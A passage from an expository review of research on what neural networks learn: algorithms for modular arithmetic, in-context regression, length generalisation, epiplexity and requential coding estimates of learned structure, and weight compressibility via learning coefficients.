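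McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies this requires grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, the number we divide by. With a modulus of 113 and 12 random frequencies, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer scores higher than every wrong one by more than half the number of frequencies. For a modulus ten times as large, 17 frequencies are enough. When they trained networks with many different moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, except in the simplest kind of perceptron, which learned all possible frequencies. Adding a layer or a learned vector for each number reduced these to a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

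The second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), argues that the two mechanisms differ little even in their details. It compared hundreds of trained networks by analysing all the units with the same frequency together. In the networks with learned attention, which were supposed to be clocks, the signals reaching these units formed the same disc of midpoints as in the pizzas. This was true even of a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The paper concludes that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

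Part of this disagreement is about how finely to describe a procedure. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard method of searching a network of links, which is the same method whether the waiting items are stored in a list or a queue. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise notes that many circuits, meaning sets of weights that do a particular job, can implement one algorithm. Different networks will always look alike if the description is abstract enough, but McCracken and colleagues' description is informative because it also predicts how the number of frequencies grows. The networks with lines and curves may fit it too, since Zhong and colleagues classified networks by how they represent single numbers, not by what their units compute. Still, researchers have argued for years over a one-layer network whose task can be stated in a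 sentence, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to identify the mechanisms of a large model.

### Networks that learn to learn

Besides fixed procedures such as addition, a transformer can learn a method of learning. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied this with linear regression. Each training sequence followed a new rule of the form y = w₁x₁ + … + w₈x₈, with eight random coefficients. The transformer received 40 examples and had to predict each y from the examples before it. At test time it had to learn each new rule in context.

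Eight exact examples normally determine eight coefficients, so with that many, any sound method gives the same answers. Comparing the transformer with different methods is more informative when there are fewer examples. Suppose there are two coefficients and one example, x = (1, 2) with y = 5. The coefficients (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit. Least squares, the standard textbook method, gives (1, 2) in its usual form, because the squares of those coefficients have the smallest sum. The transformer's predictions closely matched those of least squares, and matched other methods much less well, such as averaging the nearest examples or taking a single step of gradient descent.

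When Akyürek and colleagues added random noise to the answers, the best method became ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X contains the example inputs and y their answers, I is the identity matrix, σ² is the variance of the noise, and τ² is the variance of the true coefficients. Noisier data require more shrinkage. For every combination of σ² and τ² tested, the transformer behaved most like ridge regression with the best amount of shrinkage for that combination.

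The method a network resembled depended on its number of layers. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression even when the data had no noise, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

Different procedures can compute the same least-squares answer, so matching predictions don't show which steps the transformer took. To investigate those steps, Akyürek and colleagues trained small separate networks to read particular quantities from the transformer's internal vectors. These networks could recover Xᵀy, which several regression methods compute as an intermediate step, from around layer 7, and the fitted coefficients from around layer 12. We would expect this order from a regression algorithm, but it doesn't show which one the transformer uses. The transformer was also trained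 only on linear rules, so the task didn't require a more general method.

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) aimed for more generality. They made new tasks from pictures of handwritten digits. Each task mixed the pixels in its own random way and shuffled which label belonged to which digit. The transformer saw a series of labelled pictures from one task and had to label the next.

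The result depended on the number of training tasks and the size of the network:

- With few tasks, the transformer memorised them all. Its first guess in a sequence was as good as its last.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which of its training tasks it was facing. It improved during a sequence, but only on those tasks.
- With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved during sequences from tasks it had never seen, including ones made from pictures of clothing.

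An ordinary classifier that saw one picture at a time never made this change. The number of tasks it could handle grew only in proportion to its size, as we would expect if it stored each task separately.

After 99 examples, the transformer labelled 73.7% of digits and 62.2% of clothing pictures correctly. A network trained by gradient descent on the same 99 examples reached 70.3% and 50.8%. But on small colour photographs, the transformer scored only 19.4%, where random guessing gets 10%. One likely reason is that mixing up the pixels hides which of them are neighbours, so the transformer could not learn to use shapes. Its method works on many kinds of data but is weak on data that require built-in knowledge of images.

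Kirsch and colleagues also found that how well a network learns from examples is limited more by the amount of memory it can use while reading them than by its number of weights. Whatever it learns from the examples has to fit in that memory. An LSTM, which keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read, scored only 25.4% on digits.

Neither experiment measured how many bits the learned procedure takes up. But Kirsch and colleagues' largest networks must contain something reusable, since they could handle a practically unlimited number of new tasks. They learned it only because there were too many training tasks to memorise.

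### Longer inputs as a test

Researchers can also test for a real algorithm without examining the network's internals. Someone who knows how to add on paper can add numbers of any length. Similarly, if a network trained on short inputs also succeeds on much longer ones, which researchers call length generalisation, it has probably learned a general rule.

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) review experiments on addition, parity, copying, sorting and other tasks. They report that on most of these tasks, transformers trained from scratch seem unable to generalise to inputs longer than those they were trained on. Changing the input format or letting the network write down intermediate steps sometimes helps.

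In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, which says that a transformer will handle longer inputs than those it was trained on if the task has a short program in RASP-L. This is a small programming language designed so that its programs correspond to computations a transformer can carry out. If the conjecture is right, transformers have a bias toward algorithms that are simple to write in a particular language, which may be why parity is hard for them.

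Chen and colleagues study an ideal learner that, like one of Lattimore and Hutter's, picks the simplest rule that fits every training example. They prove that no other learner can guarantee success on longer inputs from shorter training examples than this one needs. If a machine with c internal states can follow the rule, the learner needs to see all strings only up to length 2c − 2.

Parity needs two states, one for an even count of 1s so far and one for an odd count, so the seven strings of up to two bits, including the empty string, are enough to identify it. A machine with one state gives every string the same label, so it cannot fit them. Among machines with two states, only the parity machine fits all seven. From these examples, the ideal learner would get parity right on strings of any length.

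Other kinds of rule are harder to learn. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no computable formula gives a sufficient training length from the size of the grammar. Chen and colleagues also studied programs in a language related to RASP-L. For one-layer programs, the sufficient length grows at most with the square of the precision of their numbers. For two-layer programs, the bound is a power of the precision, with an exponent that grows with the number of attention operations.

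A transformer can therefore fail on longer inputs for two reasons. Its training examples may be too short to identify the rule, in which case even the ideal learner could fail. Or the examples may be sufficient, but gradient descent arrives at something other than the simplest rule. This can happen because gradient descent, unlike the ideal learner, has limited computing time and does not search through rules in order of simplicity.

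### A simple solution that training does not find

Shaw and colleagues separated these possibilities in an experiment on parity. They first proved that a transformer with the right weights can emulate any program within given limits of time and memory. In their construction, a series of learned vectors placed before the input encodes the program, and the rest of the weights act as an interpreter that executes it step by step. A longer running time requires more layers, and more memory requires more vectors.

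The construction also keeps the description of the weights short. The interpreter is the same for every program, and all layers share one set of weights, so running a program longer does not lengthen the description. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so a step that the program repeats has to be stored again in every layer. With suitable codes for the weights, as the limits on time and memory grow, the shortest total description of a dataset is at most a constant longer than the best possible one.

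Shaw and colleagues then designed a training objective that has this property and that gradient descent can optimize. It is the usual loss plus the number of bits needed to describe the weights. The description is short if the weights cluster around a few values, because it then only has to specify each weight's cluster. Weights that can vary without affecting the output also take few bits to describe, because they need less precision.

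To find out whether this objective favours the right solution, they built a transformer for parity by hand, using a compiler that turns a program into weights. They compared it with transformers that started from random weights:

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
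| Random | Loss plus description length | About 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Loss plus description length | About 870 | 100% | 100% |

Training from random weights never came close to the hand-built solution, even though the objective clearly favours that solution, whose weights take up about 3,200 times fewer bits. The trained network did only slightly better than chance on longer inputs.

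To find the cause, Shaw and colleagues studied a smaller network that only had to copy its input and failed in the same way. The hand-built solution had several tight clusters of weights. Early in training, the clusters merged into a single broad one, so the weights could not be described as briefly as separate clusters allow. A different optimiser or a different way of encoding the weights might avoid this.

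The theorem guarantees a good result only for the best possible weights, and the constant it allows may be large compared with a real dataset. Running a program through a step-by-step interpreter also wastes a transformer's ability to do many calculations at once. The experiment matters more for the argument from generality, because some people in that debate assume that training will find a simple solution if there is one. In the experiment, a simple solution existed and the objective rewarded it heavily, but training still ended in a complicated one.

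### From toy tasks to natural data

Researchers choose tasks like modular addition because they know a short solution exists. Their successes prove that gradient descent can find a compact algorithm that nobody programmed, but we can't infer from them how often this happens with natural data, for which nobody knows whether a short solution exists.

Natural data also change the effect of weight decay. Modular addition has no exceptions, so once a network has learned the general procedure, it can drop every memorised answer without making errors. A language model that dropped the particular facts in its training text would predict worse. Weight decay removed the memorised answers from Nanda and colleagues' network, but it would therefore leave much of what a language model has memorised.

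Training on text might still encourage general learning procedures, because text contains more patterns than any model can memorise, and surely more than the 8,192 tasks that Kirsch and colleagues needed. But their tasks were scrambled versions of one another, and the number needed could be very different for tasks that have less in common.

The toy tasks also show how easily a simple mechanism can look complicated. Earlier researchers found all frequencies mixed together in networks trained on modular *multiplication*, which suggested a more complicated algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they had used the wrong kind of frequency. Multiplication turns into addition if we write numbers as powers of a suitable base. For remainders after division by 7, we can use powers of 3, since 3² = 9 leaves 2 and 3³ = 27 leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the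 exponents to get 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 2 × 6 = 12. Analysing a network in terms of these exponents separated its mixed frequencies into a few clean ones and showed that the mechanism was the same circle used for addition.

They found the right description because mathematicians had known about these exponents for centuries. No such theory exists for most of what a language model learns, so a mechanism that looks like many special cases may have a short description that nobody has thought of. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand a single layer, and they expect larger models to use more and bigger circuits.

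## Measuring learned structure in bits

Working out the mechanism of even a one-layer network takes a lot of effort. Measuring how much a network has learned may be easier, because we can estimate the number of bits without knowing what they encode. Kolmogorov complexity, the obvious measure, gives strange results for networks that teach themselves.

### What AlphaZero learned

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and that the training program is also short. Yet the trained network has tens of millions of weights and plays better than any human. Its Kolmogorov complexity is still tiny, as it is for any network trained purely by self-play, so by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

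Running a program on some data cannot raise the data's Kolmogorov complexity by more than about the length of the program. Self-play therefore adds no information in this sense, however long it goes on. A program that searches every line of play would be an even simpler description of a strong player, but it would take far too long to compute its first move.

| Description of a strong chess player | Length | Computing time before the first move |
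|---|---|---|
| Rules plus a search of every line of play | Kilobytes | Grows exponentially with the size of the board |
| Rules plus the training program | Kilobytes | Thousands of hours on specialised chips |
| Trained weights | Tens of megabytes | Seconds |

How much information AlphaZero contains depends on how much time we allow for unpacking its description. With unlimited time, the training program is enough, and it takes up only a few kilobytes. If a game starts in a minute, there is no time to run that program, so we need the weights or a compressed version that unpacks quickly. Any useful measure of what a network has learned therefore has to include a limit on computing time.

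### Sending a network by sending its data

Counting the weights at 16 bits each would overestimate the structure learned by a large network that has seen little data. Describing the training process instead of the weights can give a better estimate. The oldest way is prequential coding, which dates from 1984. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a trained network, and both start with the same untrained network and training code.

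1. Alice encodes the next batch of data using her network's current predictions. A token to which the network gave a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one to which it gave 1/2 takes 1 bit.
2. Bob decodes the batch with his copy of the network, which makes the same predictions.
3. Both train their copies on that batch, so the copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this until the data run out.

Bob ends up with the trained network even though Alice never sent him its weights. The number of bits she sent is the training loss summed over the whole run, which is the area under the loss curve.

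Bob has also received all the data, and most of the bits went on that. If the data were coin tosses, Alice would send one bit per toss forever while the network learned nothing. To estimate the information in the network alone, we subtract the bits that the same data would take if Bob had the final network from the start:

bits in the network ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(z_i) − log₂ 1/P_final(z_i)]

Here z_i is the ith batch, P_i is the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_final is the network at the end of training. This quantity is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. It is small for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and for a repeating pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

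We can check the formula on Grünwald's string of 10,000 digits, a fifth of which are 1s, using a simple counter as the learner. After n digits, k of them 1s, the counter puts the probability that the next digit is a 1 at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Its estimate starts at one half and drifts towards one fifth, and its losses add up to about 7,226 bits. If it had used the final proportion from the start, the total would have been about 7,219, so the counter has learned about 7 bits. The two-part code took 14 bits to state the exact number of 1s, but an approximate proportion predicts almost as well, and 7 bits are enough to specify one.

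For neural networks, the subtraction is only a rule of thumb. Finzi and colleagues explain that both sums are upper limits on Kolmogorov complexities, and the difference between two upper limits is not itself a limit. The theorem that motivates the subtraction also assumes unlimited computing time. So we have no guarantee that Alice could send the network by itself in that number of bits.

### Requential coding

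Alice could save most of her bits by sending Bob different data that would train his network as well as the original data would. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a code based on this idea. It uses two networks, a student that Alice and Bob both have and a teacher that only Alice has. Alice usually trains the teacher on real data.

At each step, Alice and Bob use the student and a shared random seed to generate the same long list of made-up batches. Alice compares the teacher's and the student's probabilities for these batches and picks one, using a rule that makes the chosen batches look like samples from the teacher. She sends Bob only its position in the list, and both train their copies of the student on that batch. Bob never sees the teacher or any real data, but his student gradually becomes more like the teacher.

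Each message takes roughly this many bits:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)), summed over the possible batches x

Q is the teacher's probability and P is the student's. Suppose a batch is a single coin toss, and the teacher assigns heads a probability of 90% while the student assigns it 50%. The formula gives about 0.53 bits. Once the student also assigns heads 90%, the formula gives zero. Under prequential coding, Alice would still send about 0.47 bits per toss on average, because she would have to report each outcome. Requential coding adds a small overhead to every message, which is negligible when a batch contains hundreds of thousands of tokens.

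This is a valid code for the student, and Bob can decode it in about the time that ordinary training takes. Encoding is impractical, because Alice would have to search about 2^KL candidate batches at every step. Researchers don't need to send anything, so they draw batches directly from the teacher and add up the formula's terms, which takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The total is still an upper bound on the student's description length, because the bound only requires that the code exist.

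Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on transformers with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The full prequential code was longer than the raw weights stored at 32 bits each. Requential coding used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio, the requential code was roughly one bit per weight.

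Larger networks needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, even when they had a hundred times as many weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to a model's complexity. As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, part of the reduction in bits comes from computation. The receiver has to run the larger network to decode the message, so decoding the shorter description takes more work.

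A short code also limits how much a network can have memorised, because a choice that takes few bits can't fit many examples by luck. Goldblum and colleagues make a similar argument about choosing one learner out of 100 million. For a network with 247 million weights, the code guarantees, with 99% probability, that a slightly smoothed version of the network has a loss on new text less than 0.4 bits per character above the training loss. As networks and their training data grow together, the number of bits per weight falls, and the guarantee improves.

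The area under the loss curve usually gives a figure several times larger than requential coding does. If the teacher in a requential code never changed and already predicted as well as the student ever would, Alice would have to send enough bits at each step to cover the student's whole remaining distance from the teacher. Those bits would add up to roughly the area under the curve and above the final loss. A teacher that is still learning stays only slightly ahead of the student, so Alice needs to send only the bits for a small improvement each time. Finzi and colleagues found that the two methods still rank datasets similarly, though they warn that this won't always happen.

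Even the requential figure may be too high. Qiu and colleagues note that it includes anything the student learned and later forgot, because the code can only grow during training. The code also describes the student, which is an imperfect copy of the teacher.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues wanted a definition that doesn't depend on any particular network. For a source of data X and a time limit T, they consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within T steps. The best program P* is the one that minimises

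|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E means the average over data from the source. This is a two-part code with a time limit. They call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data, short for epistemic complexity, and write it S_T. The other term is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T, which counts the bits that remain unpredictable even with the best program.

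Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives each side a probability of one half. A repeating string has little of either. The definition differs from Kolmogorov complexity on the output of pseudorandom generators, which are programs that turn a short secret key into a long string that looks random. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is never much greater than that of the key and generator together, but no fast program can predict the string without the key if the standard assumptions of cryptography are right. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a million bits of such output, time-bounded entropy is close to a million and epiplexity is close to a constant.

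Computation can create apparent structure as well as apparent randomness. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of a program that lists every string and keeps those that the proof checker Lean accepts as theorems. The program is very short, yet its output includes every theorem that Lean can express. A predictor with unlimited time could run this program, but one with limited time would do better with a longer program that stores the structures mathematicians use repeatedly.

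It is hard to prove that any data have high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues could prove only that, under cryptographic assumptions, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data, and for a million bits that logarithm is only about 20. Larger figures have to come from measurement. Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers search over neural networks. They train networks of many sizes for different lengths of time, estimate the bits in each with one of the two codes, and keep the one with the lowest total within the time limit. This search could miss a much shorter program of some other kind.

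*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a "static, in-principle quantity" because the definition takes the best program as given and ignores how a learner would reach it. This matters for transformers because Shaw and colleagues built a short solution to parity by hand, but their training failed to find it. Measured figures are less open to this criticism because they come from networks produced by gradient descent.

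### A rough figure for a trillion tokens

We can estimate the epiplexity of a large body of text without training anything, by using a published scaling law. It gives the loss of a network with N weights after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. If the network is large enough, the term with N disappears, and only the last term changes during training. The area under the loss curve above its final value is then

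∫₀^D [(D₀/u)^β − (D₀/D)^β] du = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

For text, Finzi and colleagues use the constants β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens from DeepMind's 2022 study of its language model Chinchilla. For a trillion tokens, the three factors are about 0.399, 411 and 380 million, and their product is 6.2 × 10¹⁰. The published losses are in nats, which use natural logarithms, so we divide by 0.693 to get about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 11 gigabytes.

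The 11 gigabytes of structure average 0.09 bits per token. The same law puts the unpredictable part of the text at about 2.7 bits per token, so structure makes up around 3% of the total. The 11-gigabyte figure assumes unlimited computing power. With 10²⁵ operations, about what Meta used to train its Llama 3 70B model, the formula gives about 10 gigabytes.

A practical training script is under half a million bits long, so the estimated structure is about 180,000 times as large. Unlike AlphaZero's weights, this structure can't be regenerated from the script alone, because the script contains no information about the text.

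The estimate is crude and is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It relies on the area under the loss curve, which usually gives several times as many bits as requential coding. It also extends a scaling law to networks of unlimited size and assumes that the law holds from the first token, although such laws usually fit only large amounts of data. Even if the true figure is five times lower, the network contains about 2 gigabytes of structure, more than 30,000 times the length of the script, so the trained model is still far more complex than its recipe. Overturning that conclusion would require finding a much shorter program that predicts text equally well in a reasonable time.

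### Text, chess and images

The same formula gives much lower figures for images and video. These are the results for a trillion tokens, using the constants that Finzi and colleagues list:

| Data | β | D₀ (tokens) | Estimated structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 1.49 billion | 11 GB |
| Images, 32 × 32, as pixels | 0.399 | 1.95 million | 0.6 GB |
| Images, 32 × 32, as learned codes | 0.560 | 163 million | 1.7 GB |
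| Video, as learned codes | 0.718 | 179 million | 0.9 GB |

The learned codes come from a separate network that summarises small regions of a picture. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the codes raise the estimate because they let the model focus on the picture's content. So the amount of structure depends on the encoding as well as the data. A trillion pixels is also not obviously comparable to a trillion pieces of words.

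Finzi and colleagues made a fairer comparison with requential coding. They trained networks of up to 160 million weights on text, chess games and small greyscale images, using 5 billion tokens and the same compute limit for each. The text was split into single characters, so longer tokens gave it no advantage. Text still had the most structure, followed by chess. The images contained the most information overall, but over 99% of it was unpredictable pixel detail. Qiu and colleagues also found more structure in text than in images.

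Finzi and colleagues think this helps explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks, while training on images does not. Their best evidence comes from chess, where they could reorder the data without changing its content. One network saw the moves of each game and then the final position. The other saw the final position and then had to predict the moves. Order makes almost no difference to Kolmogorov complexity, but the first network only had to play out the moves to find the position, while the second had to reconstruct a plausible game.

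The network that saw the position first had a higher loss, meaning it predicted its training data less well, and that data had higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the two networks did equally well at chess puzzles. The position-first network was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, so it had learned more that was useful elsewhere.

Other researchers later tested the link between epiplexity and transfer. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trained a separate language model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers. Models whose data had higher epiplexity did better on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.88. With only five models, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about one time in 20.

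In a more demanding test, *PRECOCIAL* (2026) trained networks on the output of many small programs and then on Wikipedia articles. Programs with higher epiplexity generally led to better predictions of the articles, with a rank correlation of 0.64, while the final loss on a program's output had almost no relation to how good those predictions were. But epiplexity was not much help in choosing between similar programs. In two of three automated searches for good programs, a program from partway through the search had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final one gave better results.

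These correlations suggest that some of the measured bits encode things a network can reuse beyond its own data, but they don't show what share. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it. Researchers also can't easily train a network to seek out structure directly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither coding method provides a low-compute signal for each batch that gradient descent could follow.

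### Simple rules that take a lot of learning

Text is complicated partly because the world contains so many facts, but experiments with cellular automata show that a learner may need a lot of structure even when the data contain no facts. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. At every step, each cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so 8 bits are enough to specify a rule.

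Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is on and otherwise stays as it is. A single cell that is on develops like this:

0001000 → 0011100 → 0100010

Finzi and colleagues gave transformers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. They compared three rules:

| Rule | New state of each cell | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
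| 30 | The same as its left neighbour, or the opposite if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | Low | High |
| 54 | Flipped if at least one neighbour is on | High | Medium |

Rule 15 is easy, since 48 steps shift the row 48 places to the right. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, as if the result were random. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly and kept falling with more computation. All three rules are equally short, so a rule's length is a poor guide to how much a learner with limited computing power will learn from it.

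The most informative experiment compared two ways for networks to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54. Direct networks output the final row immediately. Looped networks first wrote out intermediate rows, four steps apart, much as a reasoning model writes out its working. A looped network can apply the simple rule repeatedly, but it needs more computation because it produces more rows.

With little computing power, the direct networks gave the shorter total description. Their epiplexity rose with more computing power. Finzi and colleagues think the networks were learning the patterns that rule 54 produces, such as gliders (small shapes that travel along the row), and what happens when gliders collide. A network that has learned these regularities can predict roughly where the patterns will end up without simulating every step. Learning more of them improves its predictions and lengthens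 its description.

Above a certain budget, the looped networks suddenly became the better choice, and both epiplexity and the total description length dropped sharply, probably because the networks had enough computing power to learn the short rule and apply it all the way through. The evidence for both explanations is indirect because it comes from the measured bits, not from inspecting the weights.

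The researchers trained both kinds of network and recorded which kind gave the shortest description at each level of computing power, so no single network switched methods. They also gave the looped networks the correct intermediate rows during training, which made the short rule much easier to find. Writing out fewer rows, so that each prediction covered eight or more steps, gave no advantage over direct prediction. The experiment shows that a simple solution can become the best one as computing power increases, but not that a network will discover it without help.

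Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, also stresses that epiplexity need not rise with computing power and that it depends on the representation of the data. A count of the bits of structure in data is incomplete without the computing budget. For natural data, Finzi and colleagues expect more computing power to reveal more structure at any realistic budget. The laws of physics may be short, and a vast simulation based on them might in principle predict text or photographs. But nobody could run it, so a practical learner has to rely on many higher-level regularities, as the direct networks apparently did with gliders.

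A predictor can even need a longer program than the process that produced its data. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, without ever having to reason from the clues to the culprit as a reader must to predict the name.

The researchers tested this idea with sequences of eight symbols, in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next one. Each sequence had its own table of probabilities, and the transformer was shown only part of it. The program that generated the data only looked up each probability. To predict well, the transformer had to look up the probabilities it could see and estimate the missing ones by counting what had happened earlier in the sequence. Its loss fell to the level that requires both methods. Epiplexity was higher when part of the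 table was missing than when the transformer could see all or none of it, because one method was enough in those cases.

Gradient descent can produce a procedure for learning from context even when the code that generated the data contains no such procedure. This fits the argument from generality quite well, because nobody had to program it. But it also weakens the inference that simple origins lead to a simple result. A short training script and a short law behind the data can produce a trained model with a much longer description than both, if the model has to make its predictions quickly.

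A language model probably contains both kinds of complexity. Some of its bits record facts that can't be derived from any available short law, and others encode shortcuts for things that would take too long to work out from first principles. The estimate of 11 gigabytes includes both, and the shape of a loss curve doesn't show how much each contributes.

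## Compressing trained weights, and separating facts from procedures

A loss curve roughly measures how much structure a network has learned, but it doesn't show what that structure does. Researchers can learn more by compressing the trained weights to see how much of the detail matters, or by deleting some of them and testing what the model can still do.

### Bowls and valleys

The number of weights overstates a network's complexity because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Consider a network with two weights, a and b, that computes y = a × b × x. If the right function is y = 2x, a and b can be 1 and 2, 4 and 0.5, or any other pair whose product is 2. The network has two weights, but one number is enough to describe the function. Large networks have a lot of this redundancy. For example, if nothing uses a unit's output, its incoming weights can take any values.

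We can picture the loss of a model with two weights as the height of a landscape, with the weights as map coordinates. If the model computes y = ax + b, one pair of weights is best, and the loss rises around it like the sides of a bowl. If it computes y = a × b × x, the best pairs form the floor of a valley. To describe a good solution, we have to state both weights precisely in the bowl, but only the position across the valley in the second case.

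The local learning coefficient, λ, expresses this difference as a number. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant, and some landscapes add a logarithmic factor. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so the weights can vary a lot before the loss rises. Here are three simple landscapes, with a and b measured from their best values and limited to the range from −1 to 1:

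| Loss above the minimum | Shape | Area where it is below ε | λ | Extra bits to make ε 1,024 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | Bowl | πε | 1 | 10 |
| a² | Valley | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 5 |
| a⁴ | Valley with a flatter floor | 4ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 2.5 |

In a bowl with d weights, λ is d/2. Neural networks have valleys, so their coefficient can be much smaller than that.

### From volume to description length

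Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that λ also determines how many bits a good two-part code needs. Suppose Alice sends Bob a setting of the weights, followed by n data points in a code based on that model's predictions. She gains nothing by getting the average loss much closer than 1/n to its minimum, because n data points can't reveal so small a difference. The settings that are close enough fill a share of the space proportional to n^(−λ), so it takes about λ log₂ n bits to point to them. Compared with a code for somebody who already knows exactly how the data arise, Alice's message is longer by

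λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The whole number m also depends on the landscape and equals 1 in all three examples above. With a million data points, the bowl costs Alice about 20 bits and the ordinary valley about 10.

Each solution a network might reach has its own coefficient, and which one gives the shortest message depends on the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a coefficient of 10, and another has a coefficient of 100 but saves 0.01 bits on every data point. The simpler solution gives the shorter message up to about 155,000 data points, and the more complex one does after that. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian learning, which considers all settings of the weights according to how well they account for the data, favors the one with the smaller coefficient. Researchers have observed similar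 trade-offs under gradient descent but don't have a full theory of why these occur.

The theorem assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces their source exactly. Neither assumption holds for words in a text, although Urdshals and colleagues argue that we can treat long chunks of text as independent data points.

### Rounding the weights of language models

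Urdshals and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a family of openly available language models trained on the same text in the same order. They quantised the models by rounding every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. Sixteen values, for instance, take 4 bits per weight. They found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at many points during training. They then compared that number with an estimate of λ.

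Models with higher estimates needed finer rounding. Over much of training the relation was nearly linear, and a straight line explained at least 98% of the variation among the checkpoints in the fit, though the researchers left some checkpoints out. Both the estimates and the fineness of rounding needed rose during training, so the models became harder to compress as they learned.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates of λ rise fairly smoothly with the number of training steps, and the rounding threshold follows much the same curve, so many other quantities that grow during training would also have fit well. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of *bits* per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the graphs show the number of values itself. A quantity and its logarithm can both look straight only over a narrow range.

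The estimates also have problems. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the few kinds of network for which mathematicians know exact values or upper bounds, such as those without nonlinear steps and some with three layers. For large transformers, researchers move the weights randomly around their trained values and measure how much the loss rises on average. The theorems that justify this method don't cover all neural networks, and the answer depends on a setting that in principle shouldn't matter.

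For the Pythia models, the estimates were in the hundreds. Taken literally, a value of 500 would mean that a model with billions of weights needs only about 20,000 bits, even for a trillion data points. That is far fewer than an ordinary training script takes up. Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic and use them only to compare a model with itself at different stages of training.

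### Small adjustments to large models

Some experiments do find very small numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many adjustable numbers a language model needs when it learns a new task. They started from a trained model with weights θ₀ and restricted any change to the form

θ = θ₀ + P(v)

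Here v is a short list of numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that spreads them over all the weights. Gradient descent could change only v. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest v with which the model reaches 90% of the score it gets from training all the weights. If full training reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%.

For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with over 300 million weights, 207 numbers were enough to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. A similar task with pairs of questions took 774. The older, smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 for the first task and 8,030 for the second. The target is lenient for yes-or-no questions, since guessing already gets about half of them right, but 207 numbers is still little information, less than a kilobyte.

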